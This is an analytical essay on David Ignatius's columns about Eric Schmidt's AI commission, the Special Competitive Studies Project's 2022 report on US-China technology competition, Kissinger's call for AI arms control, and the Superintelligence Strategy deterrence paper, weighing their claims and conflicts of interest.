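# David Ignatius on Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project

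## Schmidt's AI commission and Ignatius's column of March 2021

David Ignatius is a *Washington Post* columnist who writes about intelligence and foreign affairs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has spent years and a good deal of his own money urging the US government to compete harder with China in technology, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021 Ignatius has written several times about Schmidt's arguments. Schmidt first made them as chair of a commission that Congress set up, and later through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the nonprofit he founded to continue the commission's work. Columnists mix reporting with opinion, often in the same paragraph, so it takes some care to tell which of Schmidt's positions Ignatius shares and which he only reports.

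Ignatius has covered the Middle East and the CIA for more than 25 years, according to his biography at Lawfare, a national security website, and he also writes spy novels. He wrote about AI in his column before he wrote about Schmidt. Reporting from a conference of business and military experts, Ignatius (2018), in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S*, noted that Congress had called for a national AI commission but that "so far it's just a concept." In the full column, which also ran as The Day's *China's lead on AI catching U.S. unprepared*, he quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who later became the commission's vice chair, but did not mention Schmidt. He complained mostly about politics. He saw a smart private sector and weak public leadership, and he thought a bitterly divided nation would not win any technology race.

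Google recruited Schmidt, a computer scientist, as chief executive in 2001. He ran the company for ten years and kept other roles there or at its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020. His work for the Pentagon began in 2016, when Defense Secretary Ashton Carter persuaded him to become the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise on modernizing the military. Fortune (2016) reported that the board would work on matters such as rapid prototyping and cloud applications and would stay out of military operations and strategy. Schmidt toured more than 100 bases as chairman, according to *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) long profile in *The Wire China*. Northrop also describes how Schmidt changed his mind about China. He argued for staying in the Chinese market after a major cyberattack on Google in 2009, but lost. By 2022 he was calling the contest with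 China over technology platforms "the defining event of the rest of our lives globally."

### The commission and its report

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 through the defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. Lawmakers wanted to know how to advance AI for national security and defense. According to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, they also wanted a study of the risks in military uses of AI, including escalation and compliance with the laws of war.

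The leaders of six congressional committees nominated two commissioners each, the Pentagon nominated two more and the Commerce Department one, according to NSCAI's list. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt. Four of the 15 members held senior jobs at large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud unit and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

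The commission released its final report on March 1, 2021. Its members reasoned that machines that perceive and act faster than people give their owners an advantage in any field, civilian or military, so a country that leads in AI gains in both. The report's strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, acknowledged that the leading indexes generally still placed the United States ahead, but gave China a reasonable chance of overtaking it within ten years. Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

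They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure, new ways of buying technology and many more technically trained staff. Their economic proposals included more public research money, easier immigration for skilled workers and a revived domestic chip industry. Schmidt and Work worried that a single plant, across 110 miles of water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and they suggested federal spending of perhaps $35 billion to bring production back.

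Some specialists rejected the premise. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who follows Chinese AI, told Northrop that the United States had an enduring lead and that people had an incentive to "trump up" China's abilities.

### A turn to industrial policy

Ignatius wrote about the report in the week it came out. The *Five Towns Jewish Home*, a weekly newspaper, reprinted the syndicated column on March 11 under the headline "A Quiet U.S. Mobilization Against China". He gave only a few sentences to AI itself. Ignatius (2021) focused mainly on how both parties were moving, "without much public debate," toward an American version of industrial policy, in which the government steers money and rules toward chosen industries where it would once have left investment to the market. He opened with Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, who had attacked "free-market fundamentalism" toward China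 in a 2019 speech. He then grouped the Biden administration, senior members of Congress and some technology executives with Rubio.

He had good grounds for the label. Schmidt and Work wrote that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy," and they compared the spending they wanted with Eisenhower's interstate highways. *The Case for Legislation* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that favors such support for industry, observed that Congress was considering steps that people would until recently have decried as industrial policy.

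Ignatius wrote that the driving fear was of China's "civil-military fusion," the policy of making civilian technology and research serve the armed forces, which would overwhelm the American effort "unless it's matched." The commissioners asked for a government-led effort to rebalance the roles of government, industry and universities. In the strategy chapter they wrote that they were not calling for a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or Chinese-style fusion, and they listed free-market principles and limited government among the values at stake. Ignatius's account needs this qualification because a reader could easily conclude from it that the commissioners wanted to copy the Chinese system.

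Ignatius treated Schmidt's Senate testimony of February 23, the source of his strongest quotation, in a similar way. In *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) did say that the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "is a national crisis," and he did call for a "hybrid approach" that would align government and business more tightly. He was speaking in a personal capacity, though he drew on the commission's work. Ignatius wrote that Schmidt wanted the hybrid approach "instead of leaving solutions to private companies." But in the same passage of the testimony, Schmidt also told the senators that companies and universities would drive most American advances, and that the country must not lose its "garage startup mentality." He argued for a government role on the narrower ground that even large technology firms cannot match China's resources or make the nationwide investments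 the country needs.

### The figures in the column

Ignatius reported that Congress had already put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense act that passed in January 2021, but he gave no source for the number. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, told two House subcommittees on March 12 only that Congress had adopted "a number of" them. Schmidt's Senate testimony identifies one clear case, a task force to plan shared computing and data for AI researchers outside the big companies. It also shows that Congress partly adopted another recommendation. The act let the defense secretary set up a steering committee on emerging technology, but without the intelligence officials the commission wanted on it. Northrop, writing in June 2022, counted 54 pieces of legislation from the commission that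 had become law. Ignatius's figure of 19 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. His description of Rubio as one of the commission's "chief sponsors" is also unconfirmed, since Rubio is not among the lawmakers the commission credits with nominating members.

The column understates the commission's request for research money. Ignatius wrote that nationally funded AI research and development "should total $32 billion" by 2026. The commissioners asked for $32 billion *per year* by then, for non-defense research alone. Schmidt also asked the senators to raise the Pentagon's AI research spending from around $1.5 billion to at least $8 billion by 2025. Together the two sums make $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment."

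The commissioners wanted non-defense funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $1 billion in 2021 and $16 billion in 2025. According to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025. That was about a fifth of the year's target. Ignatius's "mobilization" did not reach the research budget on anything like the scale he described.

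Ignatius correctly reported that the commissioners wanted the vice president to chair the Technology Competitiveness Council. He also usefully reported that the White House preferred to work through the existing National Security Council and National Economic Council. But he left out the commissioners' answer to that preference. They thought no existing body could reconcile security, economic and scientific priorities, so disputes landed on the president while outsiders ran "the gaps" between offices. The new council was supposed to close those gaps without replacing the older ones. Without that argument, readers can't easily judge whether the White House was raising a detail, as Ignatius put it, or rejecting the report's main organizational idea. The second seems closer to the truth, since Schmidt and Work compared creating the new council to founding the National Security Council.

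### Where Ignatius agreed, and where he held back

The column's clearest endorsement is a historical argument that Ignatius makes in his own voice. The government's part in breakthrough technologies "has been obvious in the past," he wrote, citing the Manhattan Project, the space program and the internet. He called the proposed mobilization similar in scale to the Manhattan Project, though not a second one. Schmidt drew a related argument from the federal grants that had helped pay for his graduate work in the 1970s and '80s. Ignatius had already used the Manhattan Project and the space race in the 2018 column as examples of the coordination AI would demand, so he did not simply take the idea from Schmidt.

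Ignatius concluded more from the history than it supports. It shows that public money can produce important technology, which hardly anyone in this debate denied, but not that Washington could pick the right projects in a field where private companies already led. The commissioners themselves warned against one of the parallels, writing in a passage Northrop quotes that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon."

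Ignatius ended the column with his reservations. "The trick," he wrote, would be to protect the American lead while keeping the economy open enough to attract the world's most talented people. Schmidt and his colleagues on the commission held the same view. They wanted more visas and green cards for skilled immigrants, and the strategy chapter includes the question of how to draw on foreign talent without letting damaging technology leak to competitors.

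Ignatius's other reservation was his own. He thought industrial policy could unlock talent and innovation but could also burden the best American companies with the "dysfunction of our broken political system." He wanted government to "spawn brainpower, not bureaucracy." Schmidt had ended his testimony by saying that "for the American model to win, the American government must lead." Ignatius accepted that government had to do more, but he was less sure that this government, with its divided politics, could do it well, a concern he had also had in 2018. He did not say what would keep the money from being wasted, so his doubt is a warning rather than an argument against the plan.

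### What the column leaves out

Weapons are the largest omission. *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise* (O'Brien, 2021), the Associated Press's report on the same document, states in its first sentence that the commission wanted the country to pursue "AI-enabled" weapons, which Google had shied away from on ethical grounds. The commissioners gave the subject a chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. An autonomous weapon can carry out some or all of its task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a human directing each step. The commissioners judged that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorizes their use and the designers have built and tested them properly. They opposed a global ban, partly because they expected Russia and China to ignore any such commitment,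 according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

The commissioners also warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could cause unintended escalation, so they asked the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They trusted the Pentagon's existing review procedures, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted that trust with the view of human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to follow the law at all. Ignatius discussed none of this in March 2021, and his silence doesn't show whether he agreed with the commission.

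He also didn't mention the commercial interests of the commissioners he named. Ignatius wrote that the recommendations mattered "because the panel included many tech luminaries," and he listed Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore with their companies. All four companies sell cloud computing. The commission was recommending a national research infrastructure centered on cloud computing, and Schmidt had suggested building it on a federation of commercial cloud platforms. O'Brien mentioned in the same AP story that the group had drawn criticism because many members worked for technology companies with big government contracts.

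VentureBeat reported on the day of the vote that Moore and Horvitz had abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 11, on accelerating AI innovation, included the research infrastructure and the $32 billion a year. Ignatius had thought the presence of four executives gave the report weight, but two of them had declined to vote on the spending figure he quoted. VentureBeat reported no abstention by Catz or Jassy. The abstentions don't prove that anyone shaped a recommendation to win business, and a commission on AI without people from the industry would have known much less about its subject. But the information would have helped readers weigh the advice. Critics later raised the same question about Schmidt's own investments.

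### From the commission to SCSP

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt kept most of its leadership together. He announced the new organization on October 5 in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive, and roughly a dozen of the staff moved with him, by Northrop's count. Work joined the board, as did Thornberry, the congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission.

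Schmidt modeled his project on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. It gathered prominent thinkers to work out a national strategy for the Cold War. Schmidt said his years on the two government panels had convinced him that the United States had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways." He added that the government could not be passive, "but it needs help."

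SCSP had nearly the same people and purpose as the commission, but Schmidt now chose the questions and funded the work. Congress had created the commission, chosen most of its members and told it what to study. SCSP was a private foundation and, according to its own press release, a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund.

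## The 2022 SCSP report and Ignatius's column on losing the AI race

SCSP published its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, on September 12, 2022, eleven months after Schmidt announced the project. By then its staff had held 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, according to the report's opening pages. The commission had dealt mainly with AI. Schmidt's new team added 5G wireless networks, biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy, and wrote far more about what would happen if the United States fell behind in all of them. Ignatius focused his column that month on their answer.

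### What losing would look like

*A Contested Future*, the introduction to SCSP's report, includes a scenario headed "What Does Losing Look Like?" In it, China captures most of the wealth from the next wave of technologies. Countries that rely on Chinese networks, including US allies, become afraid to oppose Beijing in a crisis, and some copy its methods of surveillance and control. Power grids and ports everywhere are vulnerable to Chinese cyberattack because they use Chinese equipment. China builds more cheap autonomous weapons than the United States and annexes Taiwan. It then cuts off the supply of advanced chips, which cripples the American military and starts a depression.

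SCSP's staff called a losing scenario "plausible" but gave no odds. They based this judgment on chips, 5G and AI, three recent cases in which they thought Washington had noticed the danger late. In 5G, Chinese companies were on course to control network hardware across much of the world before American diplomats and export controls slowed them. Bajraktari told reporters on the day the report was released that its "bumper sticker" was to get such technologies right "so we're not 5G'd again" (transcript, Project for Media and National Security, *AI and National Security Report*, 2022).

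Their assessment of where the two countries actually stood was much milder than the scenario. They put China ahead in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries. They gave the United States modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space and cloud computing. In AI they saw "a small lead with China catching up quickly."

### The missing office

The first chapter, SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, states that the United States "still has no process or person responsible for achieving technology ..." After the Second World War, the government set much of the research agenda together with universities and industry. Venture capital later took over part of that role, but investors mostly avoided "deep tech," which needs a lot of money and patience. Nobody in government had the job of noticing which neglected technologies mattered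 for the rivalry with China.

SCSP proposed a process to fill the gap. A network of experts inside and outside government would watch for important technologies and track what rivals were doing. Officials would choose a few technologies and write an action plan for each, covering the technical hurdles, regulation, supply chains and likely buyers. Public and private money would then fund the plans. The help could be light, like the Pentagon's 2004 contest for driverless vehicles, or much heavier, like a government technology fund.

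A permanent hub would run all this. The president could create it by executive order or Congress by law. If both failed, a public-private partnership, which sounds much like SCSP itself, could do the analysis and bring people together. SCSP now listed the Technology Competitiveness Council, which the commission had urged the White House to create in 2021, as one of two legislative proposals "worthy of study."

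Schmidt joined the press briefing by phone from a plane, on his way back from 36 hours in Ukraine. He worried that Washington would stop at the CHIPS and Science Act, the recently passed law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing. He complained that everybody assumes "we passed the Chips Act and we're done," when it was "just the beginning."

### How Ignatius presented it

Ignatius began *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* with the report's "grim message: The United States is losing the race" to develop AI. But SCSP's staff thought America still led in AI, and their press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), warned only that the country "could lose" without dramatic action.

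Ignatius supported his opening with a quotation that the United States was "unlikely to close the growing technology gaps with China" without targeted action. The sentence in the report is about technology in general and continues "by a strategy of chance." Ignatius left out those words and added, in paraphrase, that the country would fall behind in AI. The omission changes little, since "absent targeted action" already expresses most of the condition. The shift from technology in general to AI matters more, because SCSP saw no American gap to close in AI. Two other journalists, Williams and Tucker, also opened with the scenario but kept the condition, writing that all this could happen "if China surpasses the United States in key technology areas."

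He then quoted at length from what he called a "catalog of horrors," using all seven parts of the scenario except the one on cyberattacks. He didn't mention the field-by-field comparison in the same introduction, so his readers learned in detail what defeat would mean but very little about how close SCSP thought it was.

Ignatius then wrote that such scenarios had become common and "might overstate the extent of China's advantage." China's growth was slowing, clumsy government intervention had shaken its technology companies, and its aging population might not support Xi Jinping's ambitions. Ignatius included a brief reply from Schmidt, who said China remained "focused on the deeper technologies."

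Schmidt gave a fuller answer at the briefing. He expected Beijing to respond to its internal problems by "doubling down" on AI, chips, quantum computing and biology, because it saw them as the way out. SCSP's staff argued that if China's leaders know their prospects will worsen after 2030, they may take more risks before then. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are about what China's leaders want to do, and Ignatius had asked what they were able to do. A country with slower growth and fewer young workers has less to invest, however determined its government is. So I don't think either argument answers his doubt, and on this point he was more careful than the people he was interviewing.

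In the column, Schmidt said of subsidies, "China has a Chips Act every year." Ignatius explained that Schmidt meant continuous government funding, but gave no figures. SCSP put China's spending on industrial policy at nearly $250 billion in 2019 across all industries, which supports the general point. But spending on that scale had not given China the lead in chips. According to SCSP, Taiwan made 92 percent of the most advanced ones.

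Thornberry, the former congressman on SCSP's board, was blunter than the report he was promoting. "If we continue on the current path, we lose," he told Ignatius. Ignatius identifies him as one of Schmidt's advisers but does not mention that Thornberry had put Schmidt on the commission. Both of the people Ignatius interviewed belonged to the project, and he did not name the critics he mentioned.

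Ignatius again used the term "industrial policy," this time aptly. OODA Loop's *A Proactive National Technology Strategy in the Great Power Competition with China* summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Schmidt and Bajraktari called the term "a fraught label" but defended "targeted government intervention" where markets fall short. Ignatius did not repeat his 2021 worry that a dysfunctional political system would burden the best companies, though it applied at least as strongly to the new plan, which gave officials the job of choosing technologies.

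Ignatius also reported the comparison with Kissinger's 1950s project, without saying whether he found it convincing. Kissinger wrote in the report's opening letter that rivalry with China and advances in AI "mirror the situation" his group had faced. Schmidt and Bajraktari ended their preface by criticizing "a long history of misguided anxiety in American life" about whether a free society can compete with central planning. The report's scenario of losing the AI race starts a few pages later. Ignatius left out the preface's criticism, though it could have supported his own doubts.

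### Is a severe outcome enough?

Ignatius ended his column by writing that it was "hard to say" whether America was losing the AI race. He considered the report valuable because it showed "how severe a price the United States would pay" if optimism about AI proved wrong.

That is a good reason to take the subject seriously. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. But they also look at the premium, and whether a particular policy is worth buying depends on more than the size of the loss. Suppose losing would cost an amount L, the chance of losing is p without SCSP's program and q with it, and the program costs C. Then the program is worth its cost if

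(p − q) × L > C.

The column describes L vividly but gives no information about the other three. If, hypothetically, losing would cost $20 trillion, a program that lowered the chance of losing by one percentage point would be worth $200 billion, and one that lowered it by a hundredth of a point would be worth $2 billion. The column doesn't help a reader judge which figure is closer to the truth.

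The size of L can't show that SCSP's plan is the right one. Schmidt could fairly reply that when L is this large, even a small improvement is worthwhile, but the same reasoning supports any plan that someone expects to help, including one that spends the money on immigration or basic research and leaves the choice of products to the market.

The argument supports some parts of the remedy better than others. An office that tracks technologies and compares the two countries would cost little, so the severity of the outcome is almost enough to justify it. Justifying a large technology fund also requires evidence that officials would choose the right projects. The scenario also combines dangers with different causes. A chip cutoff, for instance, would hurt because the factories are in Taiwan, and an American lead in AI software would not change that.

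It would be harsh to blame Ignatius for not giving a probability, since SCSP's experts gave none either. American and Chinese capabilities are hard to compare. In the method paper for its later Tech Scorecard, SCSP noted that US intelligence analysts study China's capabilities but have no mandate to compare them with America's. SCSP's staff also conceded that their own ratings rely on expert judgment, which "introduces subjectivity." Ignatius was right to withhold a verdict, but a reader who agrees with him has reason to want better measurement and does not yet have reason to support the spending.

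### Who would benefit

When readers can't check how likely a danger is, they have to rely on the judgment of the person warning them, so that person's interests matter. Ignatius disclosed early in the column that Schmidt had paid for the report. He also included critics' arguments that directed funding would subsidize Google and other companies that were already profitable, and that Schmidt and his colleagues were advancing their industry's interests while other causes also needed public money.

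For the report's answer to the objection, Ignatius cited the need for investments that would benefit all Americans and quoted a line about the future of free societies being "at stake." The line comes from the preface, where Schmidt and Bajraktari state the premise of their work. It doesn't answer the objection, because a subsidy can serve the country and also enrich its advocates.

The column treats this as a question about an industry, but later critics focused on Schmidt's own money. Three months after the column appeared, the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, cited reports that companies in which Schmidt had invested received multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts, which may have created a conflict with his roles on the Defense Innovation Board and the commission (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2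 billion into AI companies, and the Senate's defense bill included $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. That sum is small compared with the investments and would not necessarily have reached his companies, but the $32 billion a year that the commission wanted is a more serious concern.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reported that Schmidt's financial disclosure to the commission was 38 pages long, far longer than his colleagues' disclosures, and that the public could not obtain any of it through freedom-of-information requests. So Schmidt declared his interests to the government, but outsiders could not check them against his advice. PYMNTS, summarizing another outlet's reporting, wrote in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* that funds connected to him had backed at least 57 AI companies.

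According to *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt and people close to him played a major role in shaping the chip law, and his network of investments could benefit from it. This matters for the column because Schmidt argues there that one Chips Act is not enough. The group's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* describes his personal and business connections with Chinese AI while he was warning about it. If he had money on both sides, his warnings are harder to explain as simple salesmanship.

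Before Warren's criticism, Schmidt and Bajraktari had written a general defense of SCSP, saying it was "privately funded, but it remains publicly minded and staunchly nonpartisan." This addresses motive and party but not Schmidt's investments. None of this evidence shows that Schmidt shaped his advice to make money, and people who understand a technology well enough to advise on it often invest in it. Still, Ignatius disclosed only who had paid for the report, and readers would have learned more from knowing what Schmidt owned.

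### How the forecast has aged

Schmidt's own estimates have changed. While he chaired the commission, he judged America "still ahead" and expected China to catch up within a few years, according to CBS News' *Tech giant Eric Schmidt warns China is catching up to U.S*. He told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that the United States was leading. When he returned thirteen months later, he said the country was falling behind, partly because China had more electric power for training AI models, Mao and Patel (2024) reported in the student newspaper.

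By the end of 2025, Schmidt distinguished between building the most powerful AI systems and putting AI to use. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025), he wrote that American laboratories led in the first while China concentrated on the second. He cited a poll in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37 percent of American workers. He thought the greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era."

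In 2026 Schmidt settled on an estimate of China's lag, which the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua used as a headline on July 1: *Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року* ("China is only half a year behind us in AI"). The site was reporting on a public conversation between Schmidt and the economist Alan Blinder. This was apparently the talk that Princeton's center for economic policy studies held on May 22 (GCEPS, 2026), so the estimate is probably some weeks older than the headline. Schmidt also mentioned in the conversation that he now has a data-center business. The question of his interests therefore extends to his newer advice, since his 2025 essay called for solving the energy shortages that limit computing.

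He repeated the figure in San Francisco on October 22, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), and said that a year or two earlier the gap had been one to two years. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in November 2024 that America was falling behind, unless he meant only that its lead was shrinking.

Other estimates from the same autumn agree with his. Volz and Metz reported in the *New York Times* (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026) that Western experts generally put the leading American models about six months ahead, with a clear US advantage in chips. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also estimated about six months at a Harvard event with Bajraktari in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). President Trump has been more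 confident, saying "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip that opens Brookings' June podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

SCSP's 2022 judgment that the United States had a small lead and China was catching up quickly has therefore held up well. Ignatius's opening claim that the United States "is losing" has not, at least for the most advanced models, but his doubt about exaggerated accounts of China's advantage looks sound. The United States also kept its lead without the Technology Competitiveness Council, the central office that SCSP wanted. The Tech Scorecard paper, which cites work from 2025, still describes the council as "potential." This doesn't prove that the office was unnecessary, since Washington did adopt chip subsidies and export controls, and the lead might be larger with better coordination.

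In SCSP's losing scenario, countries come to depend on Chinese technology and then defer to Beijing. The dependence now looks more likely than the rest of the scenario. Schmidt predicted in San Francisco that most countries will use Chinese AI models, which are cheaper and spread faster, so countries could come to depend on China while American laboratories are still ahead. He no longer drew his project's 2022 conclusion that China was America's "most threatening military rival." According to China Daily, which is state-owned and had reason to stress the point, he said that the competition is not zero-sum and that China is not America's enemy.

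## AI danger and arms control: the 2022 cathedral forum and the 2024 AI Expo

In November 2022, two months after his column on losing the AI race, Ignatius wrote about the danger of the race itself in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that unless the leading powers find ways to limit AI, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe." He was 99 and had negotiated the 1972 SALT treaty, which began the series of agreements capping American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Ignatius wrote that Schmidt, who was also on the panel, shared Kissinger's concerns.

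### Kissinger's argument

Kissinger started from chess, where computers play moves that no human would consider, with devastating effect. He expected AI to do the same in war, and people would then have to live with conclusions they could not explain. He had made a similar point in a conversation with Schmidt, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021). When Schmidt was describing halicin, an antibiotic that MIT scientists found by using neural networks to search 100 million compounds, Kissinger broke in to say that the scientists knew the drug worked, "but they do not know why."

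This may not matter much with a drug, since doctors can test it on patients before relying on it. Kissinger worried more about weapons that act on such conclusions by themselves. He told the cathedral audience that nuclear weapons cannot start themselves "on the basis of their perception, their own perception, of danger," or pick targets. An AI system could do both. If it mistook a military exercise for an attack, it might respond before anyone had time to check.

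Kissinger therefore wanted the American and Chinese presidents to talk. As Ignatius reported, he imagined Joe Biden telling Xi Jinping that they could destroy the world together and that "it is impossible to achieve a unilateral advantage in this." Their first principle should be not to fight a high-tech war against each other. They could then set up "relatively small institutions" to inform each leader about the dangers and keep in touch with each other about reducing them.

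The proposal is modest for someone who feared a catastrophe, and Kissinger's remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations help explain why. Nuclear weapons were large and easy to count, yet academics at Harvard, MIT and Caltech still spent years in seminars developing the concepts that arms control later used. Kissinger saw no such effort for AI within the United States, let alone with China. Starting one would also be difficult, he thought, because a government that warns a rival about a danger may reveal something the rival had not yet worked out. Small institutions would presumably have to find out what the two sides could safely discuss before anyone could draft a treaty.

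The claim that neither side can gain an advantage is the weakest step in the argument. Kissinger gave no evidence for it in the remarks Ignatius quoted. It also fits badly with the SCSP report for which he had just written the opening letter. In the report's scenario of an American loss, China uses its technological lead to take Taiwan and cripple the American military. Either SCSP had exaggerated what the winner of the race would gain, or Kissinger was wrong and both governments had a strong reason to keep racing and to suspect that the other wanted talks only to slow them down. The fear of an accidental war is more convincing, because such a war would be a disaster even for the country with the better AI.

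Ignatius mentioned that, according to US officials, China won't discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it has as many as the United States and Russia. He did not apply this to AI, but if Beijing also refuses to discuss AI until it has caught up, the policies Schmidt recommended for keeping the American lead would delay the talks that Kissinger wanted.

### Schmidt as guide and panelist

Ignatius wrote that AI had become a primary concern for Kissinger "with Schmidt as his guide." Kissinger similarly told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was trying to avoid a lecture on AI at a conference when Schmidt, whom he hardly knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. Kissinger published an essay in 2018 on how unprepared society was for AI. He and Schmidt then wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Daniel Huttenlocher, an MIT professor. They also worked together on *Genesis*, which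 the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) describes as Kissinger's twenty-second and final book.

The column has less detail about what Schmidt said at the cathedral. Ignatius wrote that Schmidt and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser in the Biden administration, had "echoed" Kissinger's concerns, but he quoted neither of them. The Georgetowner's *Man, Machine, and God* (2023), a local report on the same forum, quotes Schmidt at length, nearly all of it about competition. He said that he wanted "us to win," and that China had four times as many engineers as the United States and much faster missiles. Impressed by Ukraine's use of drones, he asked why American soldiers didn't have a hundred each.

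In these quotations, Schmidt came closest to restraint when he said that some of the responses to China's new weapons could be better defenses, without "escalating the war." The reporter may have left out more cautious statements, and Schmidt had argued for arms talks elsewhere. But people who read only Ignatius would have thought Schmidt was Kissinger's ally on arms control that evening, and would not have learned that he also asked for more drones.

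Ignatius disclosed that the event belonged to an annual program named for his parents, Nancy and Paul Ignatius. His father had been secretary of the Navy in the late 1960s. He did not mention that he was one of the hosts. Washington National Cathedral's *Ignatius Forum* lists him as a host with the cathedral's dean and Amy Ignatius, a New Hampshire judge. He also ended the column with Kissinger's answer to a question about optimism without saying who had asked it, though according to The Georgetowner, Ignatius had asked it himself.

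These omissions are small compared with the disclosure he did make. Judging by the forum's history, Schmidt's place on the panel was not a special favor. Ignatius had moderated a discussion there in 2019 on the laws of war in cyberspace, after a keynote by Microsoft's president, and he took part in a forum on nuclear weapons in 2017. He was interested in limits on dangerous weapons well before he wrote about Kissinger and AI. Still, he was no longer a distant observer by the end of 2022, because he had interviewed Schmidt about SCSP's work and hosted him at a family event.

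### Racing and restraint

Schmidt argued for both competition and restraint, and in 2021 he combined them in a reasonable way. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States and China would have a "rivalry partnership." They could cooperate on medicine, and they should hold diplomatic talks about systems that launch weapons automatically on a warning, since people might have no time to decide in a fast cyberwar. Elsewhere they would compete, and he praised the Trump administration for restricting China's access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment. He pointed out that strategists had worked out nuclear doctrines only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he wanted the conversation about AI to happen "before we do something really bad to each other."

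Competing and negotiating at the same time is not contradictory, since the Cold War powers also built missiles while they negotiated over them. It works when governments can separate the dangerous use from the rest of the technology. A promise to keep computers from launching missiles, for example, would barely limit either country's work on chips or drug research. That separation is harder with general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities like a human's, because both sides want the same capability they have reason to fear. Schmidt also said that the West was in a race to build it, and that this could lead to something like another nuclear arms race.

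*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, tried to address this harder case. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argued that no great power would let a rival get superintelligence first, because the rival might either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Each would sabotage the other's project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centers. Since every government can expect this, none should dare to try to build it first. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

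They opposed a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for the same reason, arguing that China would see it as a bid for permanent control and try to stop it. Nolan (2025) noted in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that a congressional commission had proposed such a project and that the US energy secretary had spoken of "a new Manhattan Project." Ignatius had used the comparison approvingly in 2021, but only to describe the scale of public investment.

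Kissinger and Schmidt both favored restraint, but for different reasons. Kissinger told the cathedral audience that nobody could gain an advantage, while Hendrycks and colleagues, including Schmidt, thought one side might gain an overwhelming advantage and that the others would attack first to prevent it. They also had less faith in agreements than Kissinger did. They wrote that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that make AI dangerous, and because neither side could check whether the other had stopped. Yet the standoff they described would still need a good deal of diplomacy. Governments would have to make clear which acts of sabotage to expect, and they would need inspections to tell a superintelligence project from a data center that runs ordinary consumer services. Kissinger's small institutions could have been useful for this diplomacy.

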